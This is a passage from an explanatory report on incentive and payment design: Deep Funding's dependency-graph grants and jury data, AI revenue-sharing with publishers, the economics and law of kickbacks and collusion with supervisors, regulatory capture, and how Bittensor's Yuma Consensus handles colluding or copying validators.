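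That loss deters a node only if enough other nodes already know about the transaction, because otherwise the node prefers to have fewer rivals. At least 15 nodes must therefore receive the transaction at the start. The total payment in this example is six times the fee, and combining two such rules reduces the average to at most three times the fee. The proof assumes a regular tree-shaped network of equally powerful computers, and that nodes rule out bad strategies and expect the others to do the same. Babaioff and colleagues also prove that, once chains can have three levels, no rule makes honest relaying the best choice regardless of what the others do.

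### Passing credit to the code underneath

Software projects depend on other projects, so a grant to a popular program could also reward the developers of the libraries it uses. Deep Funding tries to do this for Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, conceived it and put up $250,000 for the first round. According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), $170,000 of this was for projects, $40,000 for the AI model that best matched the judgement of a human jury, and $40,000 for open-source model submissions.

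The system represents the software as a graph, with roughly 40,000 edges linking projects to the code they rely on. Each edge has a weight, the share of credit that passes along it. Nobody could judge all the weights by hand, so competitors build models to propose them. Jurors compare a small random sample of projects, and the weights from the model closest to their answers determine how the money is divided across the whole graph.

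The originality score is the share of credit that a project keeps for its own work, and the project passes the rest upstream. The project doesn't set its own score. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, suggests that the score might be 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language with few dependencies, and 0.2 for Brave, a web browser built on Google's Chromium code. Suppose a project receives 10% of the $170,000, or $17,000. With a score of 0.8, it keeps $13,600 and passes on $3,400. With a score of 0.2, those amounts are reversed.

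A project can still try to influence the graph. Gitcoin warns that projects could add unnecessary dependencies or copy popular ones, the software equivalent of a false recruit. Even records that nobody has manipulated contain a lot of clutter, because package managers also list the dependencies of dependencies. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of a later jury tool, describes an AI program that checked how each project used the code it listed. The program cut the list from 13,099 pairs of projects and dependencies to 5,314.

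### What the jurors did

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. In each, a juror chose the more valuable of two projects and said how many times more valuable it was. When two jurors judged the same pair of core Ethereum projects, they picked the same winner 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the more varied libraries lower in the graph, agreement rose to 89%, although only 28 such pairs had exactly two votes. Jurors who thought for longer didn't seem to judge better.

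Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. Their median answer rated one project five times as valuable as the other. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that when a statistical method reconciled all the answers, the median ratio was only 1.8. If two projects shared a grant, a ratio of 5 would give the better one 83%, and a ratio of 1.8 would give it 64%. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a programming tool. After reconciliation with the other answers, Solidity received about a quarter of all funding, and the juror could not see this effect when answering.

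The method of combining the answers can matter as much as the answers. *Deep Funding*, a set of notes by a participant in the contests, points out that the pilot's formula gave 30% to a single repository, which holds proposals for changing Ethereum. Jurors thought such weights were unreasonable. The notes call for a clearer process for choosing the formula, since the formula affects both the projects' funding and the competitors' rewards.

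The new jury tool, Verdict, opened to the public in December 2025. It added AI-written summaries of the 98 projects in the round, which jurors liked, and an AI suggestion next to each comparison. The suggestions may make jurors' answers more consistent, but could also pull them towards one model's output, making the jury a less independent check on models.

After about three months, only around 20 jurors had completed the process. Most of the data came through personal requests, and nearly all the judgements about dependencies came from sessions where an organiser sat with a project's maintainers. Verdict's developer concludes that the main obstacle was motivation rather than the interface, and recommends that a project receive money only if someone connected with it completes an evaluation. This would bring in people who know the code well, but maintainers who help to set their own project's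 originality score have an obvious reason to make it high.

### From a contest to a market

Yeung and colleagues describe plans to replace the model contest with a prediction market. In the contest, a developer could submit twenty different models and win a prize if any happened to be accurate. Traders in the market have to bet money on each prediction, so they lose money when they guess badly. They can also limit their bets to projects they know about.

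Each project has a token that pays out whatever weight the jury gives that project. If a token costs 0.03 and a trader expects the jury to choose 0.05, the trader can expect to earn 0.02 by buying it, and the purchase pushes up the price. The market price then sets the funding for projects that the jury doesn't examine. The jury checks projects whose prices are volatile, and anyone can pay to have a particular weight checked. Yeung and colleagues expect paid checks to be rare because the threat of a check should discourage manipulation.

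The plan was to use these weights to distribute $350,000 in a funding round run through Gitcoin, so each percentage point was worth $3,500 to a project. A project could profit from buying its own tokens if raising its weight by a point cost less than $3,500, including any loss when the tokens paid out. The participant warns in their notes that this could happen at the last minute, when other traders have little time to respond.

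Traders also predict what jurors will say, which may differ from what the code is worth. If traders know that the jurors favour well-known projects, they will bid up those projects. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends. This would keep traders from betting on the tastes of particular jurors, but they could still bet on a bias that most experts share.

Drips, another funding system, lets each project choose how to split its income with its dependencies. A project that passes on 20% would send them $200 of a $1,000 donation. Drips needs no jury, and the developers know which libraries they use. But developers who cared only about their own income would pass on nothing, so the arrangement relies on their sense of fairness or on donors who prefer projects that share. Gitcoin suggests combining the two systems, with Deep Funding's models setting the splits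 and Drips distributing the money.

### Revenue shares for publishers and authors

Some AI companies have promised a fixed share of revenue to publishers whose material their products use. In August 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription that would pass 80% of its revenue to participating publishers. Perplexity said it would divide the money based on people's visits to the publishers' sites, citations in search answers and use by AI agents. ProRata, a start-up that also offers AI search, promises publishers half of its revenue, which it divides using its own estimate of how much each source contributed to an answer.

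In both cases, the company that owes the money also keeps the records of revenue and use, so it could understate its sales, like the retailer in a revenue-sharing contract. It could also reduce the payment without hiding any sales. Suppose it owed publishers 80% of news revenue and included a $5 news subscription in a $20 package. Publishers would get $4 if it assigned $5 of the package price to news, but only $1.60 if it assigned $2.

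An outside auditor could check the total with the company's sales records and its rule for dividing the price of a package. To check one publisher's part, the auditor would also need the logs of visits, citations and agent use. An error in those logs could move money from one publisher to another without changing the total.

Publishers then have to share their income with authors. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year AI training licence, half of the $5,000 fee. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, or about $3,000 per title. The default for most trade books was an equal split between author and publisher. These are fixed sums per book, so an author can check the payment without knowing how much the AI company earns.

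With a revenue share, an author depends on two sets of accounts, the AI company's and the publisher's. Suppose publishers get $4 from a $5 subscription and owe half of it to authors. If the AI company reports only three quarters of its revenue and the publishers report only three quarters of what they receive, the authors' $2 falls to about $1.13. An author with the right to inspect the publisher's books could discover the publisher's underreporting, but would need the AI company's records to discover the AI company's.

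## Kickbacks between payer and payee

In most arrangements so far, the payer and the payee have had opposite interests. For example, an AI company that understates its revenue gains what the authors lose. But when a principal above them covers the bill, the payer and the payee can both gain from the same false invoice.

### What counts as a kickback

A kickback is a side payment that a payee makes to whoever awarded or approved the pay, without the agreement of the party funding it. Suppose a firm's coordinator chooses a supplier for a dataset, and the firm reimburses the coordinator. The supplier charges 40 and secretly sends 5 of it to the coordinator. Even if 40 is the normal market price, the firm loses, because this supplier would have accepted 35. The coordinator also has a reason to choose this supplier over one with better data.

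US law on federal contracts defines kickbacks similarly. The U.S. Code's *Kickbacks* (2016) chapter covers anything of value, including commissions, credits and gifts, that someone gives a contractor, a subcontractor or an employee of either "to improperly obtain or reward favorable treatment".

A disclosed referral fee is not a kickback if the firm accepts it before signing. If the firm knows that the supplier will pay the coordinator 5, it can pay the coordinator 5 less. The coordinator may still favour whichever supplier pays the largest fee, but the firm has agreed to take that risk. Telling the firm a year later would not be enough, because it could no longer refuse.

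Whether a volume discount is a kickback depends on whose money the coordinator is spending. Suppose the supplier charges 40 per dataset but refunds 4 on each one after the tenth. A coordinator spending the firm's money takes a kickback if it bills the firm for 40 and keeps the 4, but if it passes the 4 on, the firm just gets a lower price. A coordinator that sells finished answers at a fixed price buys data with its own money, so it can keep the discount as part of its margin.

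A gift made after an award is a kickback if it was given in return for the award, even if nobody promised it. The first such gift can't have influenced the decision, but it gives the coordinator reason to expect another next time. The US definition covers these gifts by including the word "reward". Proving that a gift was given for the award is harder, since people also give gifts out of friendship. In *Delegation and Rewards*, Vetter (2012) used a laboratory experiment to study whether such unspoken exchanges of favours can serve as a legal substitute for bribery.

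### Invoices that both sides want to inflate

The subsidies described earlier, which stop an intermediary from buying too little from others, also create an opening for kickbacks.

Suppose the principal refunds half of all declared subcontract costs, and the true price of a dataset is 40. If the subcontractor invoices honestly, the principal refunds 20 and the intermediary pays a net 20. If the subcontractor instead invoices 60 and secretly returns 20, the refund rises to 30. The subcontractor still keeps 40, but the intermediary now pays a net 10. The pair gains 10 at the principal's expense, which they can share by having the subcontractor return a little less than 20.

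If the principal refunds a fraction *s* of declared costs and the invoice overstates the price by *x*, the payer and payee together gain *sx*, so a larger subsidy makes cheating more profitable. With the two-thirds wage subsidy from the earlier example of a job worth 1, each extra dollar falsely claimed would bring in 67 cents.

Audits can deter this. Let *p* be the chance that the principal discovers the fraud. If it does, it takes back the excess refund and charges a penalty *F*. The pair gains *sx* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *F* with probability *p*, so cheating doesn't pay if

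*pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*sx*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *sx*/(*sx* + *F*)

With a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty must be at least 90. If the pair can pay only 30, the chance of discovery must be at least 25%.

The chance of discovery is lower than the chance of an audit. If the principal audits a fifth of invoices and uncovers half of the frauds among them, *p* is 10%. An audit can miss the fraud because the intermediary's records show a genuine payment of 60 that matches the invoice. To find the fraud, the auditor must trace the 20 that came back or know that similar datasets cost 40.

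The penalty should also rise with the size of the fraud. A fixed penalty of 90 is just enough to deter an overstatement of 20, but an overstatement of 40 would still earn the pair 9 on average. But a larger penalty gives the pair more reason to bribe the auditor. If discovery would cost them the excess refund of 10 and a penalty of 90, they would pay the auditor up to 100 to stay quiet.

### Outbidding the bribe

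Much of the economic work on such bribes starts from a model in Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that he revised and published in 1986. A principal hires an agent to produce something and a supervisor to find out what the principal can't see. In the 1986 version, the supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent, and can hide evidence but not forge it.

Suppose again that a dataset costs its supplier either 20 or 40, with equal probability, and the firm must have it. The firm pays a coordinator to look for proof of the cost. When the cost is 20, the coordinator finds proof half the time. The firm pays the supplier 20 if it sees this proof and 40 if it doesn't.

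The coordinator can raise the supplier's pay by 20 by hiding the proof, so the supplier will offer a bribe of up to 20. Secret payments usually lose some value, for example because the parties use favours instead of cash. If the loss is a fifth, the largest possible bribe is worth 16 to the coordinator.

The firm can make bribery unprofitable by paying the coordinator 16 for each proof. It then spends 36 when the coordinator finds proof, which happens a quarter of the time, and 40 otherwise. Excluding the coordinator's basic fee, the firm spends 39 on average. It would spend 35 if the coordinator never took bribes, and 40 if it had no coordinator.

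If secret payments lost no value, the reward would have to be 20 and the coordinator would save the firm nothing. The firm could still reduce the amount at stake by ordering only 60% of the dataset, for 24, when it saw no proof. A low-cost supplier would then gain only 12 by hiding its cost, so a reward of 12 would be enough, but the firm would often get less data.

Rewarding the coordinator for proof backfires if the coordinator can forge that proof. A coordinator that earns 16 for every proof would claim that every supplier has a cost of 20. It could also extort money from a supplier with a cost of 40 by threatening to submit a false report.

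The working paper considers reports that nobody can check. A worker makes parts, a production engineer examines a sample, and the principal sees only that the parts have arrived. If the engineer and worker can't make side deals, a flat wage gives the engineer no reason to lie. But if the engineer and worker can secretly share money, and the principal pays less when the engineer reports more faults, the pair will always report whatever number pays them the most in total. The reports then contain no information, and the principal has no reason to hire the engineer.

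The engineer can still be useful if the principal eventually sees some sign of quality, such as customer complaints. The principal can then base the engineer's pay on that sign, which gives the engineer a reason to make the worker careful.

Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, show that it also matters when the supervisor is appointed. They cite a payroll fraud in which a supervisor gave employees better jobs, approved overtime they hadn't worked, and took the extra pay as a kickback. In their model, a supervisor appointed after the work is done is useless because its report can no longer affect the agent's effort, and it arranges whatever false report pays best.

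A supervisor appointed early enough can make a deal with the agent before the work starts. If the principal pays both of them more when the project succeeds, the supervisor gains by promising the agent fair treatment, because the agent will then work harder. This works only if the supervisor keeps its promise and the principal pays the agent directly. If all the money goes through the supervisor, its report has no direct effect on the agent's pay, so the supervisor again submits whichever report earns it the most. Angelucci and Russo therefore conclude that the principal shouldn't let the supervisor control the payroll.

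### The collusion-proofness principle

Economists often use the collusion-proofness principle to find the best scheme when agents can collude. It holds that any result a principal can get from a scheme that leads to side deals can also be achieved with a scheme under which nobody gains by making a side deal.

The argument resembles the one for the revelation principle. Suppose the firm pays 40, and a supplier with a cost of 20 gives the coordinator 15 to hide the proof. The firm could instead pay the supplier 25 and the coordinator 15. Everyone would end up with the same amount, and the supplier and coordinator would have no side deal left to make. If 3 of the 15 were lost in the transfer, the firm could pay the coordinator 12 directly and save 3.

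In these models, the threat of bribery leaves the principal worse off even though no bribes occur. A real organisation could therefore be losing from the threat of collusion even if nobody in it takes bribes.

The principle can fail if the firm doesn't know which coordinators would take a bribe. Suppose nine in ten would never accept one. If the firm offers no reward for proof, it saves 20 whenever an honest coordinator finds proof, or 18 on average per proof found. Offering every coordinator a reward of 16 for proof would stop all bribery but save only 4 per proof, so the firm does better to tolerate an occasional bribe.

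The principle also assumes that colluders can enforce their side deals, although no court would make a supplier pay a promised bribe. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) calls this assumption a simplification that gives an upper bound on what collusion can achieve.

Without a court, the supplier pays only to protect future deals. Suppose hiding the proof is worth 20 to the supplier, the coordinator asks for a bribe *b* afterwards, and each deal leads to another like it with probability *δ*. Refusing to pay saves *b* now but loses 20 − *b* on every later deal, so the supplier will pay only if *b* is at most 20*δ*. The bribe can be as high as 20 if another deal is always certain, but no more than 10 if the chance is even. In that case, a reward of 10 is enough to outbid it.

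Tirole uses this reasoning to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. These measures may help less with software. If a payment system can automatically enforce a side contract between two programs, like the binding contracts in Christoffersen and colleagues' games, the programs can collude without the prospect of future deals.

### Should the supervisor hold the budget?

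If the coordinator and supplier will make side deals anyway, the firm could simply give the coordinator the budget and let it hire the supplier openly. As explained in the first section, a firm that contracts with both can always copy this arrangement, provided that the same party designs the side deal in both cases. Delegation can therefore at best match contracting with both, and the question is whether it does worse.

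A supplier with its own contract can reject the coordinator's side deal and still do the job on the firm's terms, but under delegation a supplier that rejects the coordinator's offer gets no work. The firm can therefore improve the supplier's bargaining position with the coordinator by contracting directly. Whether delegation is costly depends on whether the firm would want to improve that position.

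As the first section mentioned, delegation can be the better choice when limits on communication force the principal to treat two producing agents identically. Laffont and Martimort (1998) explain in *Collusion and Delegation* that a principal who offers both agents the same contract has trouble making the job attractive to each while making joint lying unprofitable. Delegation avoids or eases this problem because it treats the agents differently.

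Part of the advantage comes from assuming that the agents bargain differently under the two arrangements. When the principal contracts with both agents, a neutral third party designs their side deal, but under delegation one agent makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues return to the case of a supervisor and find that delegation does exactly as well as contracting with both the supervisor and the supplier. In their model, the supplier has one of two possible costs, and the supervisor sees one of two signals, which make one cost more likely but don't reveal it. This uncertainty makes side deals less effective. For example, suppose a false report is equally likely to be worth 8 or 20 to the supplier, and the supervisor can't tell which. The supervisor will demand 20, because that earns it 10 on average, while demanding 8 would earn it 8. The deal then falls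 through whenever the report is worth only 8, which is half the time.

The principal benefits when side deals between the supervisor and the supplier fail. If the principal improved the supplier's position, the supervisor would care less about squeezing the supplier, and the two would collude more effectively. In this model, the principal therefore never wants to use the supplier's option of dealing with it directly, so it loses nothing by delegating.

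The principal also does best with a supervisor that is only partly informed. A supervisor whose signal reveals nothing is useless, while one that knows the exact cost can collude perfectly with the supplier, so the two behave like a single firm.

*Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision* (Celik, 2009) reaches a very different conclusion by assuming instead that the supervisor learns which range the supplier's cost falls in. Under a standard condition on the distribution of costs, delegating to this supervisor is worse for the principal than having no supervisor. Contracting with both the supervisor and the supplier is better than having no supervisor.

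Delegation can do harm. Suppose a dataset is worth 40 to the firm and costs the supplier 10, 20 or 30, with equal probability. The coordinator learns only whether the cost is 30, and it can't bear losses. Without the coordinator, the firm's best offer is 20, which the supplier accepts two thirds of the time, so the firm earns 13.3 on average.

Suppose the firm delegates and pays the coordinator 20 on delivery. If the coordinator knows the supplier's cost is either 10 or 20, it offers the supplier only 10, hoping to keep the other 10, but a supplier with a cost of 20 refuses. The firm would have to pay the coordinator 30 to make it offer 20. Because the coordinator wants a margin of its own, the firm can earn at most 10 by delegating.

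In *Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020), the principal decides what the supervisor learns. In a version of Asseyer's example, the dataset again costs 10, 20 or 30, but it's worth only 25, so the firm shouldn't buy it when the cost is 30. Without a coordinator, the firm's best offer is 10, which earns it 5 on average. A coordinator that knew the exact cost wouldn't help, because it would collude with the supplier.

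The firm can instead let the coordinator learn only whether the cost is 20. If it isn't, the coordinator can't tell whether it is 10 or 30. The firm pays the coordinator 20 on delivery, and the coordinator pays the supplier out of that. If the supplier refuses, the firm charges the coordinator 10.

| True cost | Coordinator's offer | Coordinator's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, accepted | 10 | 5 |
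| 20 | 20, accepted | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 10, refused | −10 | 10 |

The coordinator breaks even on average whether or not it learns that the cost is 20, so it accepts the contract. The firm earns 6.7 on average, which is the whole surplus. A kickback can't raise this total, because the firm's payment depends only on delivery and the coordinator pays for any increase in the supplier's price.

Such partial information can arise naturally when a supplier's cost depends on both the type of project and the supplier's speciality. The firm could show the coordinator the project file but hide the supplier's record on past jobs. Digital procurement systems make it easier to control what the coordinator sees, and Asseyer notes that 29 OECD countries had a national system in 2016.

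The coordinator in this example must be able to lose 10. Asseyer proves that delegation is optimal if the supervisor has a large budget or the product's value is low. If the budget is small enough and the value is high, contracting with both parties is better. The ability to absorb losses was also one of the three conditions for lossless delegation in a chain without collusion.

The results of the models that include a supervisor therefore differ mainly because the supervisor knows different things in each. With two possible costs and a noisy signal, the supplier's option of dealing with the principal is worthless to the principal. With more possible costs and a supervisor that knows the range, the option can be valuable. If the principal controls the information, the result depends on the supervisor's budget and the product's value.

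All three models assume that the supervisor and supplier each decide alone whether to accept the principal's contract. Asseyer cites work by Mookherjee and others in which the supervisor and supplier can decide together, and delegation is then always worse. A principal that delegates anyway could restore some of the supplier's bargaining power by letting it appeal directly to the principal.

### What kickbacks cost in practice

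Reliable figures on kickbacks are rare because the people involved hide the payments. Shahid and Litschig (2024), in *The Effect of Competition on Corruption*, got theirs from contractors' private accounts. They studied water and sanitation projects for the provincial government of Punjab in Pakistan. Through a contractor who paid bribes, they approached 48 others. In all, 28 chief executives agreed to anonymous interviews and shared records of 237 contracts.

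The government's engineers are supposed to award each contract to the lowest sealed bid. In about two thirds of cases, the contractors agreed on a winner and handed the engineer blank bids. The engineer filled them in so that the chosen contractor won at the maximum price. The other contractors got a promise of future work. Sometimes the collusion broke down, for example when a new contractor appeared, and the contractors submitted real bids. The table shows approximate averages per 100 of project budget.

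| | Collusion | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid | 100 | 89 |
| Bribes | 15 | almost 10 |
| Contractor's profit | 13 | 10 |
| Materials, labour and taxes | 72 | 70 |

Under collusion, the district engineer's office received about 11 of the 15, the politicians who had secured the funding about 3, and other officials about 1. Competition reduced the bribes by more than a third but didn't eliminate them, because the same engineers still had to approve the finished work. The payments to politicians conflict with the theory's usual assumption that the principal is honest.

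Shahid and Litschig allowed for differences in contractor, district, year, project size and expected duration when they compared contracts. But competition didn't occur at random, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Actual bribery may also be higher than these figures, because contractors who paid more might have been less willing to take part. The 15% matches the rate that Tran found in the records of a trading company in 2014.

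In a laboratory experiment by van Veldhuizen, participants playing public officials could accept a bribe and then choose an action that helped the briber but took money from a charity. Experienced officials on low wages accepted 91% of bribes, while those on high wages accepted 38%. This suggests that a principal can reduce bribery by paying higher wages, but the experiment didn't directly test Tirole's remedy, which is to pay for the report itself.

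*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement with 2,506 participants in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a "Monitor" could detect, report and punish it, because participants expected the Monitor to expose them. In the audit condition, the relevant chance of discovery is likewise the one the pair expects.

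Referral payments in medicine can have benefits as well as drawbacks. In Waibel and Wiesen (2021), *An experiment on referrals in health care*, participants played primary care doctors who decided how carefully to diagnose patients and whether to refer them to a specialist. The experimenters varied the fee that specialists paid for each referral. In an earlier version of the study, higher fees led to more unnecessary referrals of mildly ill patients, but fewer severely ill patients went without needed treatment, and this benefit outweighed the loss from the unnecessary referrals. These fees were regulated, which makes them closer to the disclosed referral fee above than to a secret kickback.

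*Kickbacks in Medical Expert Markets* (Felder, 2016) models a hospital with no competitors that pays doctors for referrals. The payments can improve the division of work between doctors and the hospital, but they always leave patients worse off. This result and Waibel and Wiesen's more favourable one can both be right, because Waibel and Wiesen measured overall efficiency, not the patients' share of the benefit.

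### US rules on subcontractor kickbacks

Congress passed the Anti-Kickback Act in 1986 to stop subcontractors on federal projects from paying contractors for favourable treatment. The federal procurement rules on *Subcontractor kickbacks* list what the law prohibits:

- providing a kickback, or offering or attempting to provide one;
- soliciting or accepting a kickback, or attempting to accept one;
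- including a kickback in the price that a subcontractor charges a contractor above it, or that the main contractor charges the government.

An offer is therefore illegal even if the contractor turns it down. The third prohibition covers the false invoice for 60, because the price includes the 20 that the subcontractor returns. It also covers kickbacks that the main contractor never sees, such as one between two subcontractors further down the chain, if a price charged to someone above them includes the cost.

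The law also provides for inspections, civil lawsuits and criminal penalties. Inspections raise the chance of discovery in the audit condition, and the lawsuits and penalties make the consequences of being caught more severe. Its definition of a kickback covers payments to contractors, subcontractors and their employees, but not to government officials, so a payment like those the Punjab engineers received would fall under other bribery laws.

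A private firm can put similar rules in its contracts. It would also need the right to inspect the subcontractor's accounts, since the returned 20 may be recorded nowhere else.

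## Capture of the judgement that allocates rewards

The judgement that allocates rewards is captured when it serves the interests of the people being judged, or of the judge, with or without a side payment. A manager who gives a supplier high marks in the hope of a job there is captured, even if the supplier has promised nothing. Kickbacks can cause capture, but so can friendship, ambition or a wish to avoid trouble. A firm can therefore inspect every account, find no kickbacks and still have a captured judge.

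Capture also differs from honest error, which is as likely to hurt a supplier as to help it. If a manager approves 10% of bad datasets regardless of who supplied them, the testing is at fault. If the manager approves 30% of the bad datasets from a former employer and 10% of everyone else's, the errors favour the former employer and capture becomes a plausible explanation, though the manager may just find that employer's files easier to read.

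Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often skip this last step. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it only proves that one interested observer expected capture.

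A judge can favour the people it rewards, as that manager might, or itself, like the payers in an earlier section who appraised their own suppliers and kept the difference. Judges who earn more by agreeing with each other may also copy each other instead of judging. Copying favours no particular supplier, but it saves the judges work while rewards gradually become less tied to quality.

### Who gains from a judge's silence

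The economic theory of capture comes from the study of monopoly regulation. George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation mostly serves the industry being regulated, because a small group has more at stake per member than the public does. If a pricing rule moves $1 million from a million consumers to one firm, each consumer loses a dollar and has little reason to object, while the firm would spend almost the whole million to keep the rule.

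*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published as an article in 1991) models regulatory capture with a firm, an agency and Congress. Congress sets the firm's pay but relies on the agency to find out how efficient the firm is. The agency sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but not forge, as in Tirole's earlier model of bribery. The firm can reward the agency's silence by offering a later job or personal favours, supporting the politicians who oversee the agency, or not criticising the agency in public. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a literature review, also includes models of coercive pressure.

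In Laffont and Tirole's model, a group's influence depends on what it wants as well as how much it stands to gain. A group that benefits when Congress knows less can reward the agency for hiding proof, but one that benefits when Congress knows more has less to pay the agency for, because the agency can't produce proof it hasn't found. Opposing groups don't necessarily cancel each other out. If one pays to hide proof of low costs and another pays to hide proof of high costs, Congress learns nothing either way.

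Congress can defend against capture by weakening the firm's incentives, which reduces what the firm gains from silence. In the earlier bribery example, a dataset cost its supplier 20 or 40, and hiding proof of the low cost was worth 20 because the price stayed at 40. Suppose the payer can also see what the supplier spent, though not what it could have spent. If the payer reimburses 60% of actual spending and adds a fixed 16, the low-cost supplier receives 28 and makes a profit of 8, which is the most it can now offer the judge.

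The drawback is that the supplier has less reason to save money. An improvement that takes effort worth 6 and saves 10 would be worthwhile at a fixed price, where the supplier keeps the whole saving. Under the weaker contract, the supplier keeps only 4 of the saving, so it doesn't make the improvement.

Because Congress responds to the threat of influence, a firm that could easily sway its regulator may get worse terms than one that couldn't. But this defence requires a principal that wants honest judgements. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that treating Congress as such a principal is an oversimplification, since interest groups also influence its members.

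### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people and companies in newly created tokens, mostly for AI work. It is divided into markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or storing files. Miners do the work, and validators score it. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. According to Bittensor's guide to its consensus rule, miners and validators each get 41% of a subnet's rewards, and the subnet's owner gets the rest.

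Validators divide the miners' pool but can't keep what they withhold from it, so they have no margin to protect. However, they can run miners of their own and score them generously. A storage network can catch this by demanding cryptographic proof that a miner has the file, but no such proof exists for a good essay. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains how the network relies on agreement instead:

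1. Each validator divides a total weight of 1 among the miners.
2. For each miner, the network finds the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake support. This is the stake-weighted median.
3. The network cuts any higher weight down to that level, which is called clipping.
4. It multiplies the clipped weights by the validators' stakes and adds them up for each miner. These totals determine how the miners share their pool.
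5. Each validator earns a part of the validators' pool for each miner it supported. That part grows with its stake, the clipped weight it gave the miner and the miner's own pay. The network averages a validator's claim on each miner over time, with the latest round typically counting for 10%.

Suppose a subnet has two miners, one independent and one belonging to a group of colluding validators. An honest test would give the independent miner 0.8 and the colluders' miner 0.2. The colluders hold 40% of the stake and give their own miner 1 and the independent one 0. Without clipping, their miner would get 52% of the miners' pool. With clipping, the network cuts the colluders' 1 to 0.2, because validators with the other 60% of the stake support only 0.2 for that miner. The independent miner's total is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the colluders' miner's total is 0.2, so the colluders' miner gets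 29% of the pool.

That is still more than the 20% it deserves, because the colluders lower the independent miner's total by scoring it zero. The colluders lose far more as validators, because they get nothing for the independent miner's success and only 40% of the credit for their own miner, or 12% of the validators' pool. The table shows their share of the rewards in each case, assuming the scores stay the same long enough for the averages to settle.

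| Colluders' stake | How they score | Miners' pool | Validators' pool | Both pools together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Honestly | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 40% | For themselves | 29% | 12% | 21% |
| 60% | Honestly | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | For themselves | 100% | 88% | 94% |

The rule punishes whichever side holds the minority of the stake, so colluders with 40% do better to score honestly. With 60%, their scores become the consensus. The network then cuts the honest validators' score of 0.8 for the independent miner to zero, and the honest validators, who hold the other 40%, get the same 12% that the colluders got when they cheated with that stake.

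Bittensor's own simulations suggest that a selfish group with less than half the stake could gain a majority when honest validators disagree. The simulated networks had 512 validators and miners, with the honest side holding 60% of the stake. To keep that share, the honest side had to produce 60% of the useful work when validators on the same side scored identically, 67% when their scores differed moderately and 73% when they differed widely. Selfish scores are easier to hide when honest scores differ. Bittensor concludes that, when the differences are large, a group with 40% of the stake that does 30% of the useful work could gain a majority over time. In practice, it typically observes moderate to large differences.

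A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem. If consensus required 60% of the stake, an honest side with 55% could no longer set the consensus and would have no protection. Bittensor's root governance chooses the threshold, so individual subnets can't change it.

### Did pay follow quality?

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined about 6.7 million daily snapshots of 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold tokens) from all 64 subnets then active. The snapshots begin in March 2023 and end in February 2025, when the network changed how it funds subnets. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, which also develops decentralised AI.

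In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and the best-paid 1% received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. These figures overstate the problem, because most wallets belonged to miners, who don't vote and need little stake. Some concentration also comes from small holders who choose to back the same validator. But only a small number of validators would have had to collude, and one person can control several wallets.

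Lui and Sun then calculated the correlations between stake, pay and performance within each subnet. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and pay | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance score and pay | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance score | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

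Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards stake much more than quality. The strong link with stake is expected for validators, because the formula pays them in proportion to it. The result for miners is more striking, because the formula for a miner's pay doesn't include its own stake. Lui and Sun take this to mean that stake drives miners' earnings, but the reverse is also possible, as miners that earn more may leave more of their earnings staked.

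The performance score is a bigger problem. Lui and Sun use trust, which Bittensor defines as the fraction of a miner's weight that survives clipping. It measures whether validators agree about a miner, rather than how good they think the miner is. A poor miner that every validator scores at 0.01 has full trust, while a good one that gets 0.6 from validators with 40% of the stake and 0.4 from the rest has a trust of 83%. A weak link between trust and pay is therefore little evidence of whether good work earned more. To find out, someone would have to test a sample of miners' answers independently and compare the results with what the miners earned.

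Lui and Sun suggest paying miners partly according to trust, but this would mostly reward them for being uncontroversial. They also propose ignoring the part of any wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. In their data, this would raise the fraction of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets, just as the balloon hunters could have recruited themselves under false names.

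### Judges who copy

Validators can also earn money without looking at any work. Suppose three validators with equal stakes score two miners. The first gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and the third gives each 0.5. The consensus for each miner is 0.5, so the network clips both scores of 0.6 to 0.5. The third validator loses nothing to clipping and earns 35.7% of the validators' pool, compared with 32.1% for each of the others. It could have copied its scores from the last published consensus.

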